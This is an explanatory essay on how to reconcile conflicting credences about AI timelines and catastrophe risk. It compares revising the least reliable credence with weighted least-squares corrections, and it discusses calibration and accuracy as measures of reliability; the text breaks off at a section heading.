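# Revising the AI risk credence formed by the least reliable process

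## How credences about AI risk come into conflict

A credence is a degree of belief, written as a probability between 0 and 1. People who discuss the future of artificial intelligence (AI) mostly state credences about when AI with a given ability will exist (a timeline) and how likely AI is to cause a global catastrophe, commonly called p(doom). P(doom) varies widely between people. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives 10% to 25% for Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and 99.99% for the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. A single person's credences can also contradict one another, and that person then has to decide which to change.

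Take a forecaster who is thinking about the year 2040. Let T be the statement that AI which outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive work exists by 2040. Let D be the statement that such AI causes a global catastrophe by 2040, so that D cannot be true unless T is. The forecaster holds three credences:

- P(T) = 0.80, from trend extrapolation: fitting a curve to past data on computing power or test scores and extending it.
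- P(D given T) = 0.25, from conceptual argument: reasoning from general premises about goals, incentives and training, with little direct data.
- P(D) = 0.05, from overall judgment: asking how likely the catastrophe seems, all things considered, and writing down the answer.

The second of these is a conditional credence. It measures how likely D is on the supposition that T is true, and it leaves open how likely T itself is. To get from there to an unconditional credence in D, one multiplies. Out of 100 equally likely futures, the forecaster expects 80 to contain the AI, and expects a quarter of those 80 to contain the catastrophe as well. That makes 20 futures in 100:

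P(D) = P(T) × P(D given T) = 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20

The forecaster's own figure for P(D) was 0.05.

Credences are coherent when they jointly obey the laws of probability, and these three do not. *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (Lindley, Tversky and Brown, 1978) describes a meteorologist with the same problem, who puts the chance of rain on the first day at 0.4 and the chance of rain on the second day, given a wet first day, at 0.8. Those figures imply a 0.32 chance of rain on both days, but when estimating that chance directly, the meteorologist gives 0.2. Experts make such mistakes as readily as laypeople. When one co-author estimated the probabilities of another's dying from heart failure, cancer, other diseases and unnatural causes, they added up to 0.95 instead of 1.

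Bets are the usual way to show that incoherence is harmful. Suppose the forecaster will trade at prices that match the three credences. A bookmaker pays the forecaster $5 for a ticket worth $100 if D happens, then sells the forecaster two tickets. The first costs $25, pays $100 if D happens, and refunds the $25 if T is false. The second costs $20 and pays $25 if T is true. The forecaster is now $40 down. If T is false, the refund brings back $25. If T is true and D doesn't happen, the second ticket pays $25. If D happens, the forecaster collects $125 and owes $100, which also leaves $25. The forecaster therefore loses $15 in every case, which is the gap between 0.20 and 0.05 multiplied by the $100 ticket value.

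Coherence is still a weak standard, because a forecaster who held 0.80, 0.25 and 0.20 would be safe from that bookmaker but could be badly wrong about all three.

### Why a timeline and a p(doom) rarely conflict by themselves

The contradiction in the example depends on the conditional credence. A forecaster who holds only P(T) = 0.80 and P(D) = 0.05 is coherent, and the pair implies a conditional credence of 0.05 ÷ 0.80 = 0.0625, or one in sixteen. A timeline and a p(doom) directly contradict each other only when P(D) is larger than P(T), as when someone gives the AI a 10% chance of existing by 2040 and gives a catastrophe caused by that AI a 15% chance.

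Even then the definition of D matters. Some people count catastrophes that involve weaker AI, for instance a terrorist group that uses today's kind of system to build a weapon. On that broader definition D no longer requires T, and the formula gains a term:

P(D) = P(T) × P(D given T) + P(not T) × P(D given not T)

Lindley and colleagues use the same formula to split the chance of an energy crisis into a case with an oil embargo and a case without one. With the extra term, P(D) can coherently exceed P(T). But the term doesn't help the forecaster in the example, because it cannot be negative and so can only push the implied figure above 0.20, further from 0.05.

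In practice, most conflicts need a third credence, the probability of catastrophe given the AI, which people often leave unstated. Someone who gives an 80% chance of the AI arriving by 2040 and a 5% chance of doom has accepted one in sixteen for that probability, perhaps without having thought about it. The conflict appears when the same person works through an argument about how such AI would behave and concludes that the probability is one in four.

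Some writers set out the conditional steps. Yoshua Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* asks readers for four probabilities: that within ten years people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford; that, if they do, someone will deliberately give it a catastrophic goal; that, if they do, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned; and that existing defences will protect us if either danger arises. Bengio multiplies the first probability by the chance that at least one of the two dangers arises, and then by the chance that the defences fail. With illustrative figures of 0.80 for the first, 0.30 for each danger and 0.50 for the defences, the product is 0.80 × 0.51 × 0.50, or about 0.20. The product of the last two factors, about 0.25, corresponds to P(D given T) in the running example. The figure of 0.51 is correct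 only if the two dangers are independent, which is one reason Bengio calls the result approximate.

*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, an essay from 2026, documents a real conflict of this kind. The essayist assigned probabilities to eleven claims used to argue against an AI catastrophe and multiplied the results to get about 37.5%. That figure "seemed far too high", so the essayist cut it to 3.38% on general grounds such as the low estimates of skilled forecasters. A year later the product was 42.22%, and the essayist, who now considered the earlier cut a mistake, made a smaller one, to 17.42%. Both times, the essayist adjusted the headline number without changing the probabilities of the separate claims. If those probabilities are the essayist's real credences, they still contradict the headline. If they are only the output of a model that the essayist half trusts, the essayist has yet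 to say what the real conditional credence is.

### False conflicts from mismatched terms

Some credences seem to contradict each other only because they concern different questions, and these need no revision. The formula P(D) = P(T) × P(D given T) holds only if T and D mean the same thing everywhere they appear. Their meanings are worth checking first, because people often define "doom" differently when they give a p(doom). Some mean human extinction, as Axios points out, and others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

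Credences about AI risk can differ by a factor of eighty depending on how severe an outcome they cover. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) summarises a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an unusually good record on past questions) gave a 70% chance to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. According to *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, the median superforecaster gave a 0.88% chance to an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. The two events are easily confused when both are just called an "AI catastrophe".

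Smaller differences in wording cause the same problem. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a forum post that complains about inconsistent forecasts, compares two figures from the prediction site Metaculus, about 0.5% for human extinction and about 3.5% for a population decline of at least 95%. As the post acknowledges, these are consistent if a collapse on that scale has a 14% chance of ending in extinction. A reader may find 14% too low or too high, but it doesn't violate the laws of probability.

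A comment under Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) imagines two people who misunderstand each other because they define doom differently. Alice's p(doom) of 90% is her probability that humanity loses power to AI, while Bob's 5% is his probability of extinction. Bob thinks the loss of power is 95% likely, so he is more pessimistic about it than Alice.

Differences in dates are harder to spot because people often leave the dates out. King's list of things that p(doom) can mean includes death from AI within 5 to 10 years, death from AI within 80 to 200 years, and death shortly after advanced AI arrives, whenever that may be. The superforecasters' median for the loss of a tenth of humanity rises from 0.1% by 2030 to 2.4% by 2100. A mismatch in dates could fully account for the apparent conflict in the running example. Suppose the forecaster's argument for 0.25 was about whether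 such AI would ever cause a catastrophe. AI that arrives in 2038 has only two years to cause one that counts towards D. If the forecaster thinks that such a catastrophe, if it happens, has a one in four chance of coming by 2040, the conditional credence in the formula should be 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. The product is then 0.05, so the forecaster's credences did not conflict.

Credences can also be conditional on different things. Bengio's four probabilities all assume that society makes no relevant change to its regulations. A person could accept a product of 20% and still hold an unconditional p(doom) of 5% because they think governments will probably act. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, gave each participant one of three questions about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The questions concerned future AI advances in general,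 human inability to control advanced AI, and AI advances within the next 100 years. A person could coherently give a different answer to each.

The event a timeline refers to needs to be defined as carefully as the catastrophe. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports when forecasters expected AI to succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave a 50% chance that this would happen in 2030 or earlier, and the median superforecaster gave the same chance for 2028 or earlier. This ability falls far short of T. Anyone who multiplies a probability from such a timeline by a credence about what happens once AI outperforms experts at nearly everything will get too high a probability.

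Judgments can conflict because the same term is understood differently in each. *Reconciling Incoherent Judgments (RIJ)* (Brown and Lindley, 1978) describes an official who had to weigh different harms from nuclear waste against one another. The official judged one death as bad as twenty cases of sterility, and one child born with a serious impairment as bad as two deaths. Together, these judgments imply that one such birth is as bad as forty cases of sterility, but when asked directly, the official said 1.1. The official had thought of sterility in terms of population growth in the first comparison, and as a private grief in the direct one. Once every comparison included both aspects, the official resolved the inconsistency without much difficulty and without having to override one judgment with another.

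### Three repairs and a rule for choosing among them

Suppose the forecaster has made these checks. All three credences concern the same AI, the same catastrophe and the same year, and they still conflict. At least one has to change. If only one changes, there are three ways to do it, and in each the new value follows from the other two:

| Credence that changes | P(T) | P(D given T) | P(D) | Chance of T without D |
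|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | **0.20** | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Conditional credence | 0.80 | **0.0625** | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Overall credence | 0.80 | 0.25 | **0.20** | 0.60 |

The laws of probability allow all three repairs, but the first two leave the risk of catastrophe by 2040 at 5%, while the third raises it to 20%. A government that would tolerate a 5% risk might well not tolerate a 20% risk. The first two repairs also call for different preparations, even though they give the same risk. A forecaster who changes the timeline now thinks that the AI will probably not exist by 2040, but still thinks it would be just as dangerous if it did. One who changes the conditional credence still expects the AI by 2040, but thinks that it will very probably do no catastrophic harm by then.

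Logic does not determine how to resolve a conflict between credences. Brown and Lindley note that if several conflicting judgments can change together, there are indefinitely many coherent ways to adjust them. They quote the statistician Leonard Savage, who wrote of inconsistent beliefs that "logic insists that I amend them, without telling me how to do so." Savage conceded that the theory of personal probability gives no better guidance.

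One proposed answer, the least-reliable-process rule, is to change only the credence formed by the least reliable process, and only by enough to restore coherence. A process is the way someone arrived at a credence, and its reliability is roughly how close its results tend to come to the truth. If overall judgment is the least reliable of the forecaster's three processes, P(D) rises to 0.20. If conceptual argument is the least reliable, P(D given T) falls to 0.0625. If trend extrapolation is the least reliable, P(T) falls to 0.20.

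To apply the rule, a forecaster first has to identify the process that produced each credence. That can be difficult with a p(doom), since many people give the number without saying how they reached it. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, told CNN that people who offer such estimates are "just giving you their gut feeling", according to Axios. A gut feeling counts as a process, namely overall judgment, but a person may also have taken the number from colleagues or from a half-remembered argument. The forecaster then has to rank the processes by reliability. This is the harder step, because nobody can yet compare forecasts of an AI catastrophe with outcomes.

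The last requirement is a way to compute the change. With three credences and one equation, this takes a single multiplication or division, and the discarded figure has no influence on its replacement. A forecaster who ranked their overall judgment last would move it to 0.20 whether it had been 0.01 or 0.15. Brown and Lindley questioned this feature long before anyone applied such a rule to AI. Decision analysts of their day commonly let some judgments take precedence and adjusted the rest to fit, usually favouring the figure with the more elaborate calculation behind it. Brown and Lindley accepted that some judgments deserve more trust than others, but they questioned whether the more elaborate calculation should automatically take precedence and whether a weaker judgment should count for nothing. Anyone who shares the second doubt will prefer a weighted correction, which changes every conflicting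 credence but changes the less reliable ones more.

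## Changing one credence or spreading the correction

The least-reliable-process rule resembles a habit Savage described in the 1954 first edition of *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972). He imagined a person who considers all 32 sequences of heads and tails in five coin tosses equally probable, but also thinks that four or five heads are more probable than heads on both of the first two tosses. These opinions conflict, because only six of the 32 sequences contain at least four heads, while eight begin with two heads. Savage's first inclination was to keep the judgment about the 32 sequences and give up the other, and he expected readers to agree. But he admitted that nothing in the example as stated justifies the choice.

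When opinions conflict, Savage wrote, "we sacrifice the unsure opinions to the sure ones." He complained that this distinction is vague and that he knew of no way to make it less so. He saw two difficulties with the obvious remedy, a second layer of probabilities for how likely each opinion is to be right. First, the two layers reduce to an ordinary credence. Someone who thinks 0.1 and 0.3 are equally likely to be the right chance of rain in effect gives rain a 0.2 chance. Second, the new layer seems to need another layer above it, for the same reason the first one did.

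### Credences as measurements

Lindley and colleagues quote this complaint and offer a way to deal with it. They compare a person who states probabilities to a surveyor, whose measured angles and distances usually violate plane geometry slightly. The surveyor treats all the readings as slightly wrong and looks for values that obey geometry and stay close to the readings. Lindley and colleagues do the same with credences, using the laws of probability in place of geometry. In this approach, an unsure opinion is one whose error is probably large.

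Their method assumes that each stated credence equals an underlying, coherent credence plus an error. The standard deviation of the error measures its typical size, and the variance is the square of the standard deviation. Out of all the coherent sets of credences, the method picks the one that makes this sum smallest:

(change in credence 1)² ÷ (error variance of credence 1) + (change in credence 2)² ÷ (error variance of credence 2) + …

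Squaring the changes penalizes one large change more than several small ones with the same total, so the correction spreads out. The division reduces the penalty for changing a credence with a large error, so such credences take most of the correction. In one of their examples, a man's probabilities for five possible causes of his own death added up to 0.83. If all five errors are equally large, each probability rises by a fifth of the missing 0.17, or 0.034.

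Another example from Lindley and colleagues has the same structure as the forecaster's problem. A person puts the chance of ever developing cancer at 0.40, the chance of dying from it once it has developed at 0.70, and the chance of dying from cancer at 0.35. The first two figures imply that the third should be 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28. Assuming equal and independent errors, they reconcile 0.35 and 0.28 at 0.31.

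The reconciled figure is closer to the product, 0.28, than to the direct figure because multiplying by a number below 1 shrinks an error. If the 0.40 is wrong by 0.10, the product is wrong by 0.07. The variance of the product is 0.70² + 0.40² = 0.65 times the variance of one stated credence. The reconciliation weights each figure by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. If the direct figure has a precision of 1, the product has a precision of 1 ÷ 0.65 = 1.54, and the reconciled figure has their sum, 2.54. Having both figures therefore leaves the person better informed than the direct estimate alone would, provided that the errors are independent.

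Assuming equal errors is questionable for the forecaster, who holds P(T) = 0.80, P(D given T) = 0.25 and P(D) = 0.05. The same calculation would raise P(D) to about 0.14, but it would treat an error of 0.10 as equally likely in the credence of 0.05 and the credence of 0.80. Lindley and colleagues warn that absolute errors may not suit small probabilities, where proportional errors make more sense. The result also depends on the distance measure. In *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, Pettigrew (2018) repairs credences of 0.5 in a claim and 0.1 in its negation to 0.7 and 0.3 with one measure, and to 0.83 and 0.17 with another.

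In the method described so far, error is the distance between what people say and what they would say if they expressed their own opinions perfectly. Those opinions could still be inaccurate. Lindley and colleagues give the example of a person who states a 0.6 chance that an event will happen and a 0.3 chance that it won't. Correcting only for poor expression gives a 0.65 chance that it will happen. An investigator who starts from even odds and thinks this person's opinions usually lean towards the truth ends up at 0.77, because the investigator reasons that the person is more likely to make those two statements when the event is going to happen.

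The least-reliable-process rule concerns closeness to the truth, so the errors it covers must include bad judgment as well as bad expression. The sum of squares works the same way for these broader errors, which the calculations below use.

### The running example with unequal errors

The forecaster's credences combine by multiplication, which natural logarithms turn into addition:

ln P(T) + ln P(D given T) = ln P(D)

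The left side is −0.223 − 1.386 = −1.609, and the right side is −2.996. The gap is 1.386, or ln 4, because the implied 0.20 is four times the stated 0.05.

Suppose, for illustration, that the errors in the three logarithms are independent, with standard deviations of 0.1 for P(T), 1.0 for P(D given T) and 0.5 for P(D). An error of 0.1 in a logarithm changes the probability by about 10%. An error of 1.0 changes it by a factor of 2.7, so someone equally good at such arguments could easily have arrived at 0.09 or 0.68 instead of 0.25. An error of 0.5 changes it by a factor of 1.6, which would turn 0.05 into 0.03 or 0.08.

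The sum of squares is smallest when moving any of the credences slightly further would increase it at the same rate. If the rate were higher for one credence than for another, shifting a little of the correction from the first to the second would reduce the sum. The rate is proportional to the change already made to a credence divided by its variance, so equal rates mean that each change is proportional to that credence's variance. Each credence therefore absorbs a share of the gap equal to its share of the total variance, which is 0.01 + 1.00 + 0.25 = 1.26.

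| Credence | Error variance | Share of the gap | Change in logarithm | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(T) | 0.01 | 0.8% | −0.011 | 0.80 | 0.791 |
| P(D given T) | 1.00 | 79.4% | −1.100 | 0.25 | 0.083 |
| P(D) | 0.25 | 19.8% | +0.275 | 0.05 | 0.066 |

The least-reliable-process rule would set P(D given T) to 0.0625 and leave the risk of catastrophe at 5%. The weighted correction would put the risk at 6.6%. The difference is small for most purposes, and both figures are far below the 20% that the forecaster would reach by changing P(D) alone.

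The size of the gap also provides a check on the assumed errors. If they are right, the gap has a standard deviation of √1.26, or 1.12, so a gap of 1.386 is unremarkable. If a forecaster had claimed errors of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, the same gap would be 3.7 standard deviations, and the forecaster should conclude that at least one error is much larger than claimed.

The weighted formula doesn't include this check. Brown and Lindley describe the problem in estimates of energy demand for the US Federal Energy Administration, where different methods sometimes gave answers that differed by a factor of three or more. One option was to pool the estimates, weighting each by its precision, but the precision of the pooled figure didn't depend on how far apart the estimates were. In one of their examples, one method puts the demand for lighting at 2 billion kilowatt-hours, give or take 20%, and another at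 4 billion, give or take 40%. Pooling these gives about 2.1 billion, give or take 18%. That range is narrower than either of the original ranges, even though they barely overlap and at least one of the estimates is probably wrong.

### When the two methods agree

The weighted correction approaches the single repair as one error variance grows much larger than the others. If the standard deviation for P(D given T) were 3.0 instead of 1.0, that credence would absorb 97% of the gap. The three results would be 0.799, 0.065 and 0.052, close to what the rule gives. Savage's coin is probably such a case, since most people are far more certain that the 32 sequences are equally probable than of a quick comparison between two complicated events.

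Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, study a family of corrections that choose the nearest coherent set of credences. One of the distance measures they list is zero if a credence stays the same and infinite if it changes. Using that measure for P(T) and P(D), and any ordinary one for P(D given T), gives the same result as revising P(D given T) alone. Revising only one credence is therefore equivalent to a weighted correction by someone who treats the other two as beyond question.

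The methods can also agree because errors are related. The forecaster probably used many of the same considerations to judge P(D given T) and P(D), so if one is too high, the other may well be too. Lindley and colleagues expect such positive correlations in most applications.

To see the effect, write e_T, e_C and e_D for the errors in the logarithms of P(T), P(D given T) and P(D), and s_T, s_C and s_D for their standard deviations. The correct values are coherent, so they cancel out and only the errors contribute to the gap:

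gap = e_T + e_C − e_D

Let r be the correlation between e_C and e_D, and let e_T be independent of both. The variance of the gap is then

V = s_T² + s_C² + s_D² − 2 × r × s_C × s_D

The best estimate of any one error is the gap, multiplied by the covariance of that error with the gap and divided by V. (The covariance of two quantities is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations.) For e_D, the covariance with the gap is r × s_C × s_D − s_D². Subtracting the estimated error from the stated logarithm gives the correction:

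change in ln P(D) = gap × s_D × (s_D − r × s_C) ÷ V

The direction of the change depends on the term in brackets. When r is zero, the formula gives P(D) the same share of the gap as before. When r equals s_D ÷ s_C, which is 0.5 here, the term is zero and P(D) stays at 0.05. Nearly all of the correction then falls on P(D given T), as the rule would have it. Above 0.5 the term is negative, so P(D) moves away from the figure that the other two credences imply. With r = 0.8, V is 0.46 and the change is 1.386 × 0.5 × (−0.3) ÷ 0.46 = −0.452, which takes P(D) from 0.05 down to 0.032. The same steps give the changes in the other two credences:

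| Method | P(T) | P(D given T) | P(D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least-reliable-process rule | 0.800 | 0.0625 | 0.050 |
| Weighted, independent errors | 0.791 | 0.083 | 0.066 |
| Weighted, correlation 0.5 | 0.786 | 0.064 | 0.050 |
| Weighted, correlation 0.8 | 0.776 | 0.041 | 0.032 |

When a forecaster puts P(D) at 5% but has an argument that implies 20%, the gap suggests that P(D given T) is much too high. If the errors in the two credences are nearly always in the same direction, P(D) is probably too high as well, though by less. The forecaster should then lower the 5% estimate, even though the argument implies a higher risk.

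Lindley and colleagues found that correlations usually have little effect on reconciled probabilities. In their example, a person judges the chance of an energy crisis to be 0.7 directly and 0.65 indirectly, by considering whether new solar technology arrives. The reconciled figure is 0.67 with or without a correlation of 0.5, but the correlation reduces its precision from three times that of the direct judgment to one and a half times. However, the direct and conditional judgments in that example have equally large errors, so P(D) could move the wrong way only if the correlation exceeded 1, which is impossible. The forecaster's errors are unequal, and a correlation of 0.8 halves the reconciled risk.

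The size of the gap is some evidence against such a strong correlation, because errors that nearly always move together should mostly cancel out and leave a small gap. With r = 0.8, the gap's standard deviation is only 0.68. If the errors are normally distributed, a gap as large as the forecaster's would then occur about one time in 25, compared with about one time in five if the errors were independent.

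### A ranking or a set of ratios

Someone can apply the least-reliable-process rule knowing only which process is least reliable. The weighted correction requires the ratios between the standard deviations of the three processes' errors, and any correlations between those errors. It doesn't require the absolute sizes of the errors, because doubling all three standard deviations leaves each credence's share of the gap unchanged.

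Two forecasters who rank the three credences the same way get the same answer from the rule, but they can get very different weighted corrections. Suppose a second forecaster also trusts the timeline most and the conceptual argument least, but thinks the three are close in reliability, with standard deviations of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5. The weighted correction then gives 0.60 for P(T), 0.13 for P(D given T) and 0.078 for P(D). This forecaster's credence that the AI will arrive by 2040 falls by 20 percentage points, compared with one point for the first forecaster.

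It's hard to supply the ratios with any confidence. People can give a range for each credence, as Lindley and colleagues had a subject do, but the ranges are also judgments and may conflict and need reconciling. Hess and Levine suggest thinking of each credence as if it were the frequency of an event in a number of independent trials. With a suitable distance measure, the right weight for each credence would then be its number of trials.

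On that reading, the illustrative errors correspond to about 3 trials for P(D given T), 25 for P(T) and 76 for P(D). Few people would claim that their overall judgment about an AI catastrophe contains as much information as 76 observed cases, even if the equivalent error, a factor of 1.6, seems modest. If the standard deviation for P(D) were 1.0, equivalent to about 19 cases, the reconciled risk would be 10% instead of 6.6%.

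Economists faced a similar difficulty when they began to compile national accounts. According to the entry *John Richard Nicholas Stone* in The Concise Encyclopedia of Economics, the British government asked Richard Stone, David Champernowne and James Meade during the Second World War to estimate the resources available for the war effort. This line of work set out national income as double-entry accounts, whose two sides have to match, but estimates from different sources rarely do. In a 1942 paper on the precision of national income estimates, Stone, Champernowne and Meade proposed removing the discrepancies by weighted least squares, with weights based on the compilers' own judgment of each figure's reliability.

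Suppose that income records put the national total at 100, spending records put it at 106, and the compilers think the typical error in the spending figure is twice that in the income figure. The spending figure then has four times the variance, so the compilers apply four fifths of the correction to it, and both totals become 101.2. The practice has lasted. Istat (1995), the Italian statistics office, published a volume with a session on balancing national accounts, which includes a paper by Sefton, Solomou and Weale on balanced accounts for the United Kingdom from 1920 to 1990.

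National accounting shows that people can use weighted corrections without measured error rates. But national accountants have an advantage over the forecaster because they produce the same kinds of figures every year and can see which ones change most as fuller records arrive.

### What each method gains and risks

If the assumed errors are right, the table shows the typical error in each credence after each kind of correction. It gives these as standard deviations of the logarithms, for independent errors of 0.1, 1.0 and 0.5. "Equal shares" means splitting the gap into three equal parts, as someone might do if they had no idea which process to trust.

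| Correction | Error in P(T) | Error in P(D given T) | Error in P(D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Change only P(D given T) | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Change only P(D) | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Change only P(T) | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Equal shares | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Weighted | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

With the correct ranking, the least-reliable-process rule cuts the error in P(D given T) from 1.00 to 0.51, which is close to the 0.45 that the weighted correction achieves. That is a good reason to prefer the rule when the errors differ widely and nobody can quantify them. The rule also leaves the timeline unchanged, which is convenient for someone who uses the timeline to make other decisions. And it's easy to explain, because a critic can see which credence changed and dispute the ranking without working through a set of assumed variances.

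A forecaster who ranks the processes wrongly and so changes P(D) doubles its error, and one who changes P(T) turns the most accurate of the three credences into the least accurate. When two processes are close in reliability, a slight change in judgment can reverse their order and, under the rule, move the risk from 5% to 20%, whereas a weighted correction would move it only slightly. Spreading the correction can also make a credence worse. Equal shares slightly improve P(D) but nearly quadruple the error in the timeline, because they change a reliable credence to compensate for errors in the others.

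A theorem by Predd and colleagues, which Hess and Levine discuss, gives a different reason to spread the correction. It concerns proper scoring rules, which reward forecasters for stating what they really believe. Each such rule has a matching measure of distance. The coherent set of credences nearest to an incoherent set, by that measure, scores better than the incoherent set whatever happens.

The person in the earlier example gives an event a 0.6 chance of happening and a 0.3 chance of not happening. One proper scoring rule penalises each credence by the square of its distance from the truth, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The total penalty for the original credences is 0.25 if the event happens and 0.85 if it doesn't. Raising both credences by 0.05 reduces these penalties to 0.245 and 0.845. Raising only the 0.6 to 0.7 changes them to 0.18 and 0.98, which is clearly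 better than the original if the event happens but clearly worse if it doesn't.

The theorem has limited force for the forecaster. The guaranteed gain can be tiny, as it is here, and a person with good grounds to trust the 0.3 could reasonably prefer to change only one credence. Also, the theorem covers credences in events, such as D, and does not apply directly to a conditional credence such as P(D given T).

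Both methods still depend on a judgment about which processes to trust, and the older literature gives reasons for opposite answers. Savage quotes the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who held that the laws of probability are useful because they replace an evaluation that is hard to make directly with easier ones. On that view, we should usually revise P(D) to match the product of P(T) and P(D given T), since the purpose of breaking a question into parts is to avoid answering it directly.

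Brown and Lindley argued that a direct judgment may deserve more trust than a calculation that requires someone to imagine an unfamiliar hypothetical situation, particularly when the direct judgment draws on similar cases whose outcomes the person has been able to check. P(D given T) is a judgment about an unfamiliar hypothetical, because nobody has seen AI that outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive work. But the forecaster has no similar cases with known outcomes to support P(D) either.

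## What it means for a credence to come from a reliable process

The usual starting point for judging how reliable a process is is process reliabilism, a theory about plain beliefs. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, argued that a belief is justified if the process that caused it tends to produce true beliefs. Perception, memory and good reasoning mostly do, but wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often don't. We regard beliefs formed in these less reliable ways as unjustified even when they are true.

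For Goldman, a process is a repeatable procedure that turns inputs, such as experiences or earlier beliefs, into new beliefs. It has to be repeatable because a single act of forming a belief can't have a success rate of 80%. Since reasoning can't be expected to reach the truth from false premises, Goldman calls it conditionally reliable if its conclusions are mostly true when its premises are true. Multiplying P(T) by P(D given T) is perfectly reliable in this sense, but the product will still be wrong if the inputs are. Similarly, an argument about AI catastrophe can have no faulty steps and still end in a poor credence because its premises were poor.

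A credence of 0.25 is neither true nor false, so Goldman's success rate doesn't apply to it. In *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence*, Tang (2016) shows that we also can't measure reliability by counting how often the statements themselves turn out to be true. Suppose we know that it rains on 90% of days in our city, and we still give rain a credence of 0.51 every day. If it then rains every day for a month, all the statements we thought more likely than not were true, but our credences were still much too low.

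### Calibration and accuracy

A process is calibrated if the credences it produces match how often the statements are true: 20% of the statements that receive a credence of 0.2 are true, 70% of those that receive 0.7, and so on. Dunn (2015), in *Reliability for Degrees of Belief*, proposes that this is what reliability means for credences. To measure it, put all the statements with the same credence into one group. If b is a group's credence, r is the proportion of its statements that are true and w is the group's share of all the statements, then

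calibration score = sum over all groups of w × (r − b)²

A score of zero is perfect. The main alternative is accuracy, often measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared distance between the credences and the truth. Again, lower is better. The two measures are related, because the Brier score is the calibration score plus a second quantity, the refinement score:

refinement score = sum over all groups of w × r × (1 − r)

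The refinement score measures how well a process separates true statements from false ones. It is low when each group consists almost entirely of one or the other.

Three weather forecasters each give a probability of rain every morning for 100 days, 20 of which are wet. The first knows that it rains on a fifth of days and says 0.20 every morning without looking at any other data. The second looks at the data and says 0.80 on 20 days, of which 16 are wet, and 0.05 on the other 80, of which 4 are wet. The third sorts the days the same way but says 1 instead of 0.80 and 0 instead of 0.05.

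| Forecaster says | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 every day | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| 0.80 or 0.05 | 0 | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| 1 or 0 | 0.010 | 0.070 | 0.080 |

The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. The third is the only one with a calibration error, but has half the first one's Brier score. So the least reliable of the three is the third by calibration but the first by accuracy. The forecaster's P(D) = 0.05 could have come from a process like the first. If one in twenty feared technological catastrophes happens, a person who assigns 5% to each will be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about AI.

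Dunn nevertheless prefers calibration, and explains why with a birdwatching example. One process gives a credence of 0.7 that there is a cardinal in a tree whenever it registers a red patch there. Since 70% of such patches are cardinals, it makes the best possible use of red patches. Another process gives a credence of 0.6 that there is a blue jay whenever it registers a blue patch, although 95% of those are blue jays. This second process makes poor use of blue patches, but it has the better Brier score (0.17 against 0.21, where lower is better) because blue patches are much better evidence than red ones.

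Anyone who compares credences about different questions faces the same problem. A calibrated process that always outputs 0.05 has a Brier score of about 0.05, while one that always outputs 0.80 has a score of 0.16. By this score, a timeline credence would look less reliable than a p(doom) simply because it was closer to even odds.

Tang objects that calibration isn't enough to justify a credence. Someone who gives rain on Wednesday a credence of 0.2 because it rains on a fifth of days is not justified if they have also seen strong evidence that Wednesday will be wet. Tang therefore ties each credence to its grounds, the evidence the person bases it on. A credence of x in a statement is justified if statements of that kind are true in about a proportion x of the cases where someone has those grounds, and if this still holds when the person's other evidence is added.

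Pettigrew, in *What is justified credence?* (2018), argues that Dunn's and Tang's accounts, with some repairs, count the same credences as justified. Pettigrew's complaint is that neither explains why anyone should want such credences, and his answer is that they can be expected to be the most accurate. Suppose that statements of a certain kind are true in a proportion p of the cases where someone has the forecaster's grounds. The expected Brier score of a credence x is then

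p × (1 − x)² + (1 − p) × x² = (x − p)² + p × (1 − p)

The last term depends only on the evidence, so the forecaster can't change it. The term before it is zero when x equals p. For the blue jays, the two terms are 0.1225 and 0.0475, which add up to 0.17. For the cardinals, they are 0 and 0.21.

Given a fixed body of evidence, then, the calibrated credence is also the most accurate one, and the two measures diverge only when the evidence differs. We can also use the formula to define the error in a credence x as its distance from p, the figure that the forecaster's whole evidence supports. A correction should reduce this error, which isn't larger just because the question is hard.

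Two calibrated processes can assign different credences to the same case. Dunn imagines 100 patients who each have a swollen finger, which is broken in 70 of them. One process uses only the swelling and assigns every patient a 0.7 credence that the finger is broken. A second process also uses pain, and assigns 0.9 to the 50 patients in severe pain, of whom 45 have a broken finger, and 0.5 to the 50 with little pain, of whom 25 do. Both processes are perfectly calibrated, but their credences differ for every patient. Dunn thinks a doctor should rely on the second, because it uses all the evidence the first uses and more.

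The forecaster's conflict could have the same explanation. Perhaps the 0.05 came from the history of technological scares and the 0.25 from an argument about how AI systems learn goals. Both processes could be well calibrated on the evidence they use, in which case neither is at fault. The forecaster would then need to work out what all the evidence supports together, which might be neither figure.

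### Noise and bias

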